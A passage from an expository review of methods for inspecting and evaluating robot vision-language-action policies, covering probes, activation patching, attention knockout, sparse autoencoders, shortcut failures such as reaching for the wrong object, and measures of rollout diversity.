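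Most recent studies examine VLAs, which are usually transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words of the instruction and small patches of the camera image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, partly through attention, which passes information between tokens. Many VLAs combine a vision-language model, or backbone, that processes the images and the instruction with a smaller action expert that uses information from the backbone to produce the movement.

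### Four methods

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain certain information. Researchers record the activations *h* at one layer in many situations, label each situation (for example, with the cup named in the instruction) and fit weights so that *w* · *h* + *b* predicts the label. They then test the probe on new situations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the policy may never use it. The policy that always reaches for the left cup still receives the instruction, so a probe could probably predict the named cup from its activations almost perfectly.

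Activation patching tests whether information affects behaviour. Researchers run the policy on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some chosen way, and save the activations. They then repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activations at one layer with those from the clean run. In the notation of Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the effect at layer ℓ is

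effect(ℓ) = *M*(*a*ℓ ← *a*ℓ,clean) − *M*(*a*ℓ,corrupt),

where *M* is any number that describes the output, such as how far the hand moves to the left.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses scenes with two objects, such as a banana and an apple. Suppose that in the clean run the banana is on the left, the apple is on the right and the instruction asks for the banana. The corrupted run can ask for the apple, swap the two positions, or do both. Comparing the three cases helps to identify what the copied activations contain:

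| What the copied activations contain | Only the request differs | Only the positions differ | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fruit to take | Arm is redirected | No change | Arm is redirected |
| Where each fruit is | No change | Arm is redirected | Arm is redirected |
| Where to reach | Arm is redirected | Arm is redirected | No change |

In the last column, the arm reaches left in both runs, for the banana in one and the apple in the other, so copying "reach left" changes nothing.

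Attention knockout prevents some tokens from attending to others, such as action tokens to the instruction, while the rest of the network runs as usual. If success collapses, the policy needed that connection, at least without retraining to adapt to its loss. If nothing changes, the policy didn't need the connection in that scene, but the same information may have arrived through another one.

The fourth method, the sparse autoencoder, does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the policy's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list:

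*z* = TopK(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc),  *ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec.

TopK keeps the largest *k* values, often 64, and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Researchers can then check when a feature is active, for example whenever the gripper closes. To test a feature's effect, they change its value in *z* and add the resulting change in *ĥ* to the original activations.

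An accurate reconstruction can still leave out something the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained an autoencoder that accounted for 99.9% of the variation at one layer of OpenVLA. When they replaced the activations with the reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tried. OpenVLA picks each of seven numbers per action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it pick a different value, and these errors accumulate.

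Despite such problems, some internal concepts clearly influence movement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in OpenVLA by the words they made most likely, then held groups of them at a high activation. The hand moved about 28% farther on average with "fast" neurons active than with "slow" ones.

### Earlier work on game-playing agents

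Researchers edited the internals of game-playing agents before they turned to robots. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues traced which parts of the screen raised or lowered a CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward. They found features that responded to coins, enemies and other obstacles. When they edited the agent's weights to blind it to particular hazards, it failed more often because of those hazards. This was good evidence that the agent had used the features to avoid them. But a feature for coins does not show that an agent will go wherever the coin is, and Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin when it was moved.

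*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. It identifies 11 channels, each a kind of map of the maze, that track the cheese's location. Raising an activation at another point on one of these maps could draw the mouse there, although this gave only partial control. The network therefore represented the cheese, but it also tended to steer the mouse towards the top right corner. Researchers already knew about that tendency from the mouse's behaviour, so the internal analysis helped explain a known failure.

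### Does the scene choose the movement?

In March 2026, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared five VLAs and ACT, a policy that takes no instructions. They concluded that the visible scene largely selects the movement and that language matters mainly when the scene leaves the task unclear. Part of their evidence comes from blank instructions. Here are some of the success rates on LIBERO, in per cent, with the correct instruction and with none:

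| Policy | Object suite | Spatial suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96 | 92 → 58 | 98 → 12 |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60 | 98 → 48 | 94 → 10 |
| π0.5 | 91 → 32 | 91 → 55 | 93 → 6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 → 70 | | 97 → 0 |
| SmolVLA | 89 → 0 | | |

All the Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the picture cannot show which task to do, and every policy tested on them nearly always failed without an instruction. On the Object suite, the effect of removing the instruction ranged from almost no loss to complete failure. The version of SmolVLA trained on LIBERO is a clear exception to the general conclusion, but a version trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of rollouts on the easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one.

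In all five VLAs, a linear probe identified the kind of instruction given with over 99% accuracy. The policies therefore encoded the instruction even where it made little difference to their success.

Grant and colleagues also used activation patching over whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations during task A and inserted them, step by step, while the policy faced the scene and instruction of task B. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task might look for the right object in scene B, while one that replays coordinates would repeat the movement from A. π0.5's actions resembled those of task A more than those of task B 99.6% of the time. The rates were 99.8% for X-VLA, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Random activations of the same size gave 45.5% in π0.5, which is close to chance.

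The 99.6% reveals less about π0.5's strategy than it seems to. The policy's action expert has 18 layers, and Grant and colleagues replaced the activations of all the action tokens in the last two. By then, the network has nearly finished choosing a movement, so inserting activations from one run into another will mostly reproduce the first run's movement, whatever strategy led to it. A policy that carefully located every object would probably behave the same way.

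The choice of measure affects some of the other rates. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes the 60% of steps that were too close to call. GR00T's rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when the comparison uses the hand's velocity instead of the full action.

A test on a real arm supports the narrower conclusion that a policy's late activations specify a place rather than an object. When Grant and colleagues inserted late activations from another task, the arm carried out that task in 26 of 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with 1 of 48 for random activations. They then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 rollouts with the inserted activations. The intact policy went to the new position, so it could use the camera to work out where to go.

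Several predictions follow from this account. One is that moving an object away from its training position should make a policy fail, which LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus had already shown in 2025. Another is that more varied training data should make a policy harder to override. Reducing the number of demonstrations tenfold had no effect, but that experiment changed the amount of data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of variety.

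### The right word and the wrong object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, began by keeping a scene from LIBERO's Object suite and asking four policies for a different object that was visible and within reach. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the four, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, had also learned to predict future camera images, so such training does not guarantee that a policy will follow instructions. On real robot arms, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

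They then used linear probes to identify the requested object from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T. The probes did this almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not erase the word. But this is weak evidence of understanding, because the probes read the average activations of the instruction tokens, which include the object's name. They could succeed even if the policy did not connect the words "BBQ sauce" with what the object looks like.

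The instruction did influence the policies' calculations. Random sentences changed the actions decoded from intermediate layers the most, followed by new targets and then the names of absent objects. But a large change in the predicted action isn't necessarily a change toward the right object. In one example, π0.5's attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

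Jiang, Cao and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action by adding up each source's contribution to the action tokens through attention. For π0.5, the instruction's share was about 26% to 28% on LIBERO and 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. This measure seems a poor guide to how much the policy depends on the words, because replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's successes by about a third both on LIBERO's Object suite and in RoboTwin's standard scenes.

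Their comparison of π0.5 before and after fine-tuning is more informative. They divided the instruction activations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene and the target explain. The part that only the scene explains is

*U*scene = *R*²(scene and target) − *R*²(target alone),

and the target's part is defined in the same way. After fine-tuning, the scene's part grew and the target's part shrank in all 12 components at every analysed layer from the second onward. A shift like this might serve as a warning sign before any rollouts. Here the researchers already knew about the failures, however, and they say explicitly that their results do not establish a cause.

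### Two shortcuts and two routes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that VLAs can go to the wrong object for two reasons. They tested six policies on five tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the scene's original target stood, which the paper calls a scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood during training, which it calls an instruction shortcut. These three policies respond to the words, but use them to recall a location.

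When the requested object moved, five of the six policies nearly always closed the gripper at the object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts. After a wine bottle moved, the share of π0.5's attention from the bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%, while in π0 and π0-FAST the attention did not follow the bottle.

To find out whether π0.5 used this information, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. The image route runs from the instruction through the image tokens to the action tokens, and the direct route runs straight from the instruction to the action tokens. They counted only closures that another task's training position could not explain, which left 29 successful reaches in 200 rollouts. This number fell to 0 when they blocked the image route and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct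 route. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts with the direct route blocked.

This is strong evidence that the two routes compete. The image route guides the arm to the object's current position, while the direct route pulls it toward the old one. In familiar scenes both routes lead to the same place, so success rates in those scenes cannot reveal the conflict.

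Zhang and colleagues used the result to change the policy's behaviour without retraining it. If *v* is the movement update that π0.5 calculates, blocking each route in turn gives the image route's contribution, *v*g, and the direct route's contribution, *v*d. They replace *v* with

*v* + *a* · *v*g − *b* · *v*d,

where *a* strengthens the image route and *b* = 1 removes the direct one. On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved objects, the share of rollouts that reached the target rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The failure was known before anyone looked inside, but the explanation led to a new prediction about behaviour, and the prediction was correct.

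The study seems to contradict Jiang, Cao and colleagues, who found that π0.5 mostly went for the original object when asked for another one. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. In Li and colleagues' experiment on the Object suite, targets had stood in only two positions during training, so a policy that goes to the requested object's training position will sometimes arrive where the original target stands. Jiang, Cao and colleagues would count that as a preference for the original target, while Zhang and colleagues chose scenes that distinguish such a preference from going to the requested object's training position. The scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the studies also used different sets of requests.

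### Why the findings on language differ

An attention-knockout study, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, shows how much depends on the policy and on the route that researchers block. These are the success rates on LIBERO, in per cent of 200 rollouts per suite:

| Policy and blocked route | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
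| π0.5, from text to action | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, from images to action | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, between text and images | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, from text to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, from images to action | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% of rollouts when its action tokens could not read any text, but mostly failed when text and images could not exchange information. Because a policy cannot do well on that suite without the instruction, the instruction must have reached the action through the image tokens, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. These results cast doubt on Shi and colleagues' conclusion that language has a limited role in π0.5 because the policy relies mainly on a route from images to action.

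OpenVLA fails completely when the text route is blocked, but this doesn't prove that it follows instructions well. The text comes after the images in its input, so the text tokens can collect information about the scene. Blocking them may therefore remove visual information as well as words.

Wulff and Cangelosi studied smaller changes to the instruction. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that were not in the scene, and leaving the instruction blank. They then used patching to locate the effects in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and only weakly to the names of absent objects.

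Wulff and Cangelosi's measure *M* is the error relative to the original demonstration. If the instruction is changed from "left" to "right" and the policy correctly plans to go right, its error rises. As they acknowledge, the study therefore shows that certain words influence the planned movement, but not whether the influence is correct. They also see no conflict with Grant and colleagues' findings, because a changed word can alter a policy's calculations without altering whether it completes the task.

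Most of their layer-by-layer results come from a cheaper approximation called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of *M*:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (*a*ℓ,clean − *a*ℓ,corrupt) · ∇*M*.

The approximation's correlation with real patches was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, it gave the wrong sign. The paper's detailed account of π0.5, including the claim that it responds more to verbs than to nouns, is therefore much less secure than its account of GR00T.

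Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. In Fei and colleagues' tests, for example, OpenVLA-OFT coped with blank instructions but not with changed targets. Patching and knockout can detect an influence that doesn't change the outcome, either because it is too weak or because its effects along two routes cancel out. π0.5 can use the instruction to choose a task on the Goal suite and still go to the wrong place on the Object suite.

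### Can internal measurements come first?

All these studies of language began with policies whose weaknesses were at least partly known. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, propose a measurement that could be made before the first rollout. They trained seven VLAs and variants on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so that the viewpoint alone identified the task. They then tested them with the instruction for one task and the viewpoint of the other. Their shortcut rate is the share of these test rollouts in which the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl.

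The proposed measurement, the action margin, uses the average final-layer activations of the action tokens. For a mismatched input with activations *h*, let *c*task be the average for the training combination with the same instruction, and *c*cue the average for the one with the same viewpoint. Then

*m* = (‖*h* − *c*task‖ − ‖*h* − *c*cue‖) / ‖*c*task − *c*cue‖.

If *h* is 2 units from *c*task and 6 from *c*cue, and the two averages are 8 units apart, then *m* is −0.5, which predicts that the policy will follow the instruction. A positive *m* predicts that it will take the shortcut. The calculation needs no new images, because one can pair the first images from one task's demonstrations with the other task's instruction.

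Gerigk and colleagues compared the margin with the shortcut rate for seven models at three sizes of viewpoint difference, giving 21 combinations. Kendall's correlation was 0.83, so the margin put roughly nine out of ten pairs of combinations in the right order. This is the most direct evidence from VLAs that an internal measurement can predict a shortcut. But the 21 combinations are not independent. The researchers had also built in the shortcut and knew which two cues to compare, so the margin would not reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. And because the final-layer activations are so close to the action, the margin may do little more than detect which way the arm is about to move.

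They also used attention knockout to trace the shortcut through the layers. In the three models they plotted, visual information pulled the action tokens toward the task associated with the viewpoint in the early layers. In SmolVLA, which took no shortcuts, language largely reversed this pull in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, the effect of language was weak or in the wrong direction. A backbone's general ability did not predict the result. The variant built on Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest backbone on general benchmarks, had a low success rate and often took the shortcut.

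*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports a different sort of prediction. Its patching experiments measured how far a patch moved the planned path τ toward the path for the other object:

*E* = ⟨τpatch − τoriginal, τother − τoriginal⟩ / ‖τother − τoriginal‖².

A value of 0 means no shift in that direction, and 1 means a full shift. MolmoBot's action expert reads from 36 backbone layers. Patching the connection to layer 24 alone gave a value above 0.5, and patching three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 also had a narrow band of influential layers. Within the backbone, early activations of the object's name determined which object the policy chose, while later text tokens carried its location.

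If the action expert gets most of its useful information from this band, a policy should still work without the other connections. A MolmoBot trained with only layers 23 to 25 connected succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 rollouts, compared with 46.9% for the original. Among versions adapted from the original with equal extra training, one that kept only the connection to layer 24 reached 44.5%, and one that kept only the connection to layer 12 reached 17.8%. On a real robot, a π0.5 restricted to three layers succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full version. The internal finding came before these tests and correctly predicted behaviour, but the tests measured ordinary success rates, not failures in new conditions.

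The largest test of internal measurements as predictors is older and involves much simpler policies. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 image encoders, which compress a camera image into ten numbers. They used these encoders to train 11,520 policies to make a simulated robot finger reach or push a cube. They trained the policies on cubes in four colours, then tested them on colours that only the encoder had seen, colours that neither the encoder nor the policy had seen, a sphere instead of a cube, and a real robot.

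A policy's reward in training correlated with its reward on colours in the encoder's training data, but not on colours new to the encoder. Träuble and colleagues found a better predictor for new colours. They trained a small network to read the cube's position and other facts from the encoder's ten numbers, then measured the network's errors on images with unfamiliar colours. Encoders with smaller errors tended to produce policies that earned more reward under similar changes. Across 960 policies trained in simulation, smaller errors also correlated with better performance on the real robot. The researchers used these errors to help select 50 policies, and about 80% of those brought the real robot's finger within 5 centimetres of a green or blue cube.

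Across thousands of policies, this internal measurement predicted success under new conditions, which a success rate could not do. Training the small network takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to learn to reach. But the measurement requires labelled images of the new conditions, or at least of similar ones, so it is partly a test under changed conditions. It also measures only whether the encoder still represents the cube correctly, and a policy can have the wrong strategy even if its encoder does this perfectly. How neatly the encoder separates facts such as colour and position did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for how much information the encoder captured.

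### Objections and replies

Several of these measurements use only the start of a rollout. Gerigk and colleagues calculate the action margin from the first image, and *Causal Analysis* patches the first moment, when both objects are visible. A policy might choose the right object at the start and rely on a shortcut later, like the policies that skipped a step because they judged their progress by the number of burgers left. Gerigk and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that policies soon end up in different situations, which would make their activations hard to compare. It is better to follow up with complete rollouts, as both studies did. Zhang and colleagues also used them to test their knockouts.

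The studies also cover few models. All eight of the 2026 studies of VLAs described here include π0.5, and most rely on LIBERO. When they compare models, the results often differ, so a finding about one policy is weak evidence about another. This matters a great deal to anyone asking whether such inspections predict failures in general, though less to an engineer inspecting one particular policy. Answering the general question requires testing many policies, as in Träuble and colleagues' experiment.

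Patching can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant and colleagues found that, at one layer, only 0.4% of their inserted activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. They reply that random activations, which are at least as unusual, did not make the policy carry out the other task. The inserted activations therefore had a specific effect, but an effect in an abnormal state may still be a poor guide to what the policy normally does.

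Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, so it is easy to find one that seems to fit a story after the fact. Jin and colleagues guard against this by defining events without looking at the features. They pick out key moments from the hand's path, then group similar moments by the camera images, the robot's state and how far the task has progressed. They then rank every feature by how sharply it changes at those events and compare the top ones with randomly chosen features. In OpenVLA, changing the top-ranked features had the strongest effect on behaviour. In π0.5's backbone, changing single features had almost no effect, while in its action expert, changing features made the policy break down whichever ranking they used.

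A policy may still use a concept even if switching off a feature that represents it has no effect. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, the success rate stayed the same in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that each concept is spread over several features, so the others can make up for the loss of one.

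## What do repeated rollouts and the manner of success add?

A tester can learn more from ordinary rollouts by recording what the policy does as well as whether it succeeds. This doesn't require new test conditions or access to the policy's activations. Two policies with the same success rate may differ in how many ways they attempt a task, or in how often they drop things and hit the table.

Rollouts can vary because the tester changes the conditions or because the policy behaves differently under the same conditions. Rollout diversity means only the second kind of variation. A policy tested on a perturbation suite with hundreds of conditions can still make the same movement in all of them.

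### Measuring variety

To measure rollout diversity, a tester runs a policy repeatedly from the same start and sorts the rollouts into categories, such as which object the robot moved first. If a share *p*k of the rollouts falls into category *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*k log₂ *p*k.

It is 0 bits if every rollout falls into one category and 1 bit if two categories are equally common.

*Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade et al., 2026) used this measure to compare two versions of the VLA Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The original refines random numbers into a movement in five steps. The simplified version keeps most of the network but draws each movement from a normal distribution in a single step. On 50 simulated household tasks, the original succeeded in 58.2% of rollouts and the simplified version in 57.6%.

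They then ran each version 32 times in each of six scenes, always with the same starting images, robot state and instruction. In the first dishwasher scene, the original moved the cup first in 19 rollouts and the bowl first in 13, so its entropy was

−(19/32) log₂(19/32) − (13/32) log₂(13/32) ≈ 0.97 bits.

Here are the counts for all six scenes, with the entropies we calculated from them:

| Scene | Original: first object moved | Entropy (bits) | Simplified: first object moved | Entropy (bits) |
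|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher 1 | Cup 19, bowl 13 | 0.97 | Cup 15, bowl 17 | 1.00 |
| Dishwasher 2 | Dish A 32 | 0 | Dish A 32 | 0 |
| Lunches 1 | Vegetable B 30, vegetable A 2 | 0.34 | Vegetable B 31, vegetable A 1 | 0.20 |
| Lunches 2 | Garlic A 30, chicken A 2 | 0.34 | Garlic A 32 | 0 |
| Leftovers 1 | Vegetable 28, chicken 4 | 0.54 | Vegetable 32 | 0 |
| Leftovers 2 | Vegetable 32 | 0 | Vegetable 32 | 0 |
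| Average | | 0.37 | | 0.20 |

The simplified version was less varied, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. So two policies with nearly the same success rate can differ in rollout diversity. But the result depends on how the rollouts are categorized. When Saied and colleagues compared the full order in which the robot moved the objects, the averages were 0.93 and 0.82 bits, and the interval for the difference included zero. They also picked the six scenes during an exploratory search, so the scenes do not show how common such variety is.

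An entropy of zero is weak evidence that a policy has only one way of starting. In the second lunch scene, the original began with the chicken in 2 of 32 rollouts and the simplified version never did. If the simplified version also had a 1-in-16 chance of beginning with the chicken, it would still never do so in 32 rollouts about 13% of the time.

More varied first choices did not go with more success in these scenes. The first dishwasher scene produced the most varied first choices, but neither version completed the task in any of its 32 rollouts. Most of the successes came from the second leftovers scene, where both versions always started with the same object and succeeded nine times each. This does not show that variety causes failure, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

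### Variety within and across conditions

The entropy has to come from rollouts in the same condition. If a tester pools rollouts from different conditions, the total splits into two parts:

*H*(behaviour) = *H*(behaviour | condition) + *I*(behaviour; condition).

The first part is the average entropy within each condition, which is the rollout diversity. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the behaviour depends on the condition. Suppose the instruction in the two-cup example names the left cup half the time and the right cup half the time:

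| Policy | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within a condition (bits) | Dependence on the instruction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the named cup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pooled entropy cannot distinguish the policy that follows the instruction from the one that chooses at random. Rollout diversity cannot distinguish it from the one that always goes left, so that comparison needs a directional test.

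### A robot that learned one strategy of two

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) includes a task called TuckBox, in which a real robot arm has to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The arm can slide the bin into place, or first pick it up and move it to a better position. The demonstrations included both strategies, with twice as many using sliding, but the trained policy only ever slid the bin.

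For the test, Agia and colleagues changed how the mass was distributed inside the bin. The change was invisible to the camera but made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every time.

Repeated rollouts with the original bin could have shown that the policy had dropped one of the two strategies in the demonstrations. If it had reproduced the demonstrations' mix, it would have picked up the bin in a third of its rollouts. The chance of seeing no pickups would then be (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, in eight rollouts and about 1 in 25,000 in 25 rollouts. A tester who knew what was in the demonstrations could therefore have noticed the loss quickly.

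Those rollouts would not have shown that sliding was the riskier strategy. To learn that, someone had to know how sliding depends on the bin's mass or try a different bin. Suppose that after the change sliding always fails and picking up always works. A policy that always slides then succeeds in 0% of rollouts and one that always picks up the bin succeeds in 100%, but both have the same rollout diversity, an entropy of 0 bits. A policy that picks a strategy at random in the demonstrated 2:1 ratio has an entropy of 0.92 bits and succeeds in 33%.

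A varied policy would at least have made the danger easier to diagnose, because the tester could have compared its successful rollouts with its failures. It could also do better than 33% if it detected that sliding had failed and switched to picking up the bin. But choosing a method at random from the same start is no evidence that a policy can recover in this way.

Agia and colleagues repaired the policy by working backwards from its failures. Their method estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in a rollout, counts a successful rollout as +1 and a failed one as −1, and averages over the rollouts:

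score(demonstration) = average of [±1 × its total influence on the rollout's actions].

In TuckBox every rollout counted as −1, so the demonstrations that had most encouraged sliding got the lowest scores. A policy retrained on demonstrations selected using these scores picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. The method used rollouts with the altered bin, so it explained and repaired a failure that had already happened.

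Two other selection methods partly rewarded consistency, so they rated the picking-up demonstrations lower in quality because those movements varied more. The retrained policies kept using sliding, the strategy that failed. Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on the TuckBox data and found that it still benefited from selecting demonstrations, so its broad pretraining had not taught it to avoid the fragile strategy.

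In a second task, the policy had both strategies but often chose the wrong one. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of horizontal and vertical pulls, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. The policy's choice depended too much on the background and too little on the stacked book. Tested against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in only 44% of rollouts, which the new selection raised to 84%.

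### Measuring what behaviour depends on

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, measures this sort of dependence directly. The tester gives the agent one of two pieces of information, then brings it to the same observation *o* and compares its choices. The behavioural distance is

*d*(π) = Σ |π(*a* | *o*, first information) − π(*a* | *o*, second information)|,

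summed over the possible actions *a*. It is 0 if the information makes no difference and 2 if the agent never chooses the same action in both cases.

The main example is a small grid where the reward is at one of two places, and an agent can make a detour to find out which. One policy makes the detour and uses the answer, and its behavioural distance is 2. Another skips the detour and always goes to the same place, so its distance is 0. A third, which combines policies by majority vote, has a distance of 1. When the reward was at the usual place 90% of the time, the policy that skipped the detour earned a high reward. When Galozy lowered that to 10% without retraining, its reward fell sharply, while the policy that made the detour did about as well as before. Across mixtures of these two policies, performance under the reversed odds roughly followed behavioural distance rather than reward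 under the original odds.

A short argument explains why a small distance limits robustness. Suppose the two situations require different actions and the distance is ε. The probability of any single action can then differ by at most ε/2 between them, so the probabilities of the two correct actions add up to at most 1 + ε/2. The smaller of the two is therefore at most 1/2 + ε/4. If a wrong action costs at least Δ, the policy's expected return in its worse situation is at most

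*V*max − (Δ/2)(1 − ε/2).

With a distance of 0, the policy must lose at least Δ/2 in one of the two situations. (Galozy's published limit has ε in place of ε/2. It is also correct, but less strict.)

The limit works in only one direction, because an agent that always went to the wrong place would also have a distance of 2. GR00T-N1.6 came close to this when it responded to "red" by moving down, where the red object had been in training. A directional test catches this mistake, so it is the better choice when the tester knows the correct actions.

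The gridworld is also too small to support strong conclusions about robots. It has two possible goals, and the tester already knows which piece of information matters. The result for the mixtures follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because giving the detour-making policy a larger share raises both the distance and the reward under reversed odds.

A second experiment, with trained networks, is more informative. The agent saw a signal, had to remember it through a series of distractions, and then chose an action. Galozy trained networks with both signals equally common until the distance exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one signal in 98% of episodes. Reward under these odds stayed close to the maximum, but performance under reversed odds got worse and the average distance fell to 1.37. With a 60% imbalance, the average distance ended at 1.94. Using larger networks did not prevent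 the decline. Galozy reports that the distance began to fall before performance on the rare signal did, which would make it an early warning, at least in a task this simple.

### Do more varied policies generalise better?

Variation across a policy's rollouts can be noise, so it doesn't necessarily mean the policy has alternatives that would help it cope if its usual approach stopped working. Saied and colleagues built a policy that moves a point across a plane, past an obstacle and towards a goal. At each step it draws its movement from a single normal distribution whose average depends only on the point's position. Small random deviations near the start grow until some of the 128 rollouts pass the obstacle on one side and the rest on the other.

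A tester who counted routes would measure close to 1 bit of entropy. But the policy never compares the two routes, and its rule does not depend on the obstacle. If someone blocked one side, the policy would still go that way in about half its rollouts.

Saied and colleagues removed the randomness from real policies' movements by having simplified versions always make the average movement, and success fell only slightly. Over the 50 tasks, it fell from 57.6% to 56.6% for the version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which could be due to chance, and from 21.9% to 19.7% for a version of GR00T N1.5. Random variation may help a robot get past a point where it would otherwise stay stuck, but these tests did not include changed conditions.

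*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that treat inconsistent behaviour within a rollout as a sign that a failure is coming. A policy should also do the same thing every time when a task has only one good solution, such as when only one cup matches the instruction.

The best-known argument for diversity is about populations of policies rather than one policy's rollouts. Quality-diversity methods train a collection of policies that all perform well but behave differently, in the hope that at least one will still work when conditions change. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) compared six methods on a simulated two-legged walker and then changed the ground's friction or the robot's mass.

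They measured diversity with the Vendi score, exp(−Σ λi ln λi), where the λi are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between policies, scaled to add up to 1. The score can be read as the number of effectively different policies, and it is 1 if all of them behave alike. Robustness is the total reward of each population's best member over the range of friction or mass:

| Method | Vendi score | Robustness to friction | Robustness to mass |
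|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.17 | 1,430 | 296 |
| SMERL | 5.54 | 496 | 71 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.36 | 1,226 | 272 |
| Aurora | 2.88 | 1,309 | 261 |
| RegularQD | 1.57 | 30 | 13 |
| DvD-ES | 1.06 | 1,204 | 114 |

The most diverse population was also the most robust. But DvD-ES, whose members behaved almost identically, did far better than SMERL, which had the second most diverse population. Across all six methods, we calculate a Spearman correlation between diversity and robustness of 0.49 for friction and 0.54 for mass. Six methods are too few to distinguish these correlations from chance, and the methods also differ in how well they train a walker.

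Scoring the best member favours large populations as well. If each of 100 policies independently had only a 5% chance of coping with a change, the probability that at least one would cope is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis partly address this by counting the members that still earned at least 90% of the best original reward. AutoQD had the most such members at every level of friction they tried, but this count also tends to rise with population size. A robot would still have to find out which member works, usually by trying several in the new conditions.

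None of this shows that a single policy with more varied rollouts generalises better. A good test would be to take many policies with similar nominal success rates, measure how varied their rollouts are from identical starts, and check whether that variation predicts their success after a change.

### How a policy succeeds

The manner of a rollout includes the path the robot took, how smoothly it moved, and what it hit or dropped. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) recorded such details for six policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks. In 104 comparisons on measures other than success, the policy with the highest success rate on the task had the best value only 34 times (33%). They conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality.

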